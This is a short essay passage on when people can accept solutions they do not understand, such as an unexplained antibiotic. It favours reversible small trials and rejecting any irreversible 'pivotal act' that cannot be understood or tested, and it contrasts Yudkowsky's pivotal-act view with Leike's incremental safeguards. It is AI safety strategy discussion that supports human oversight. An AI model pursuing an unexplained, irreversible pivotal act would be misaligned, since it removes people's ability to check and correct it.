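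A more flexible policy would let people use a solution they don't understand when a failure would be small, visible and easy to reverse. For example, they could test an unexplained antibiotic in a dish. For anything they couldn't undo, they would demand an explanation, independent criticism and as many small trials as possible. This policy would keep most of the benefits of solutions like halicin, but it would reject any pivotal act that people could neither understand nor try on a small scale. Yudkowsky would consider it useless, because he thinks only a pivotal act will keep the world safe. Leike plans to improve safeguards a little with each new model, so under his approach people would lose much less by refusing a proposal.
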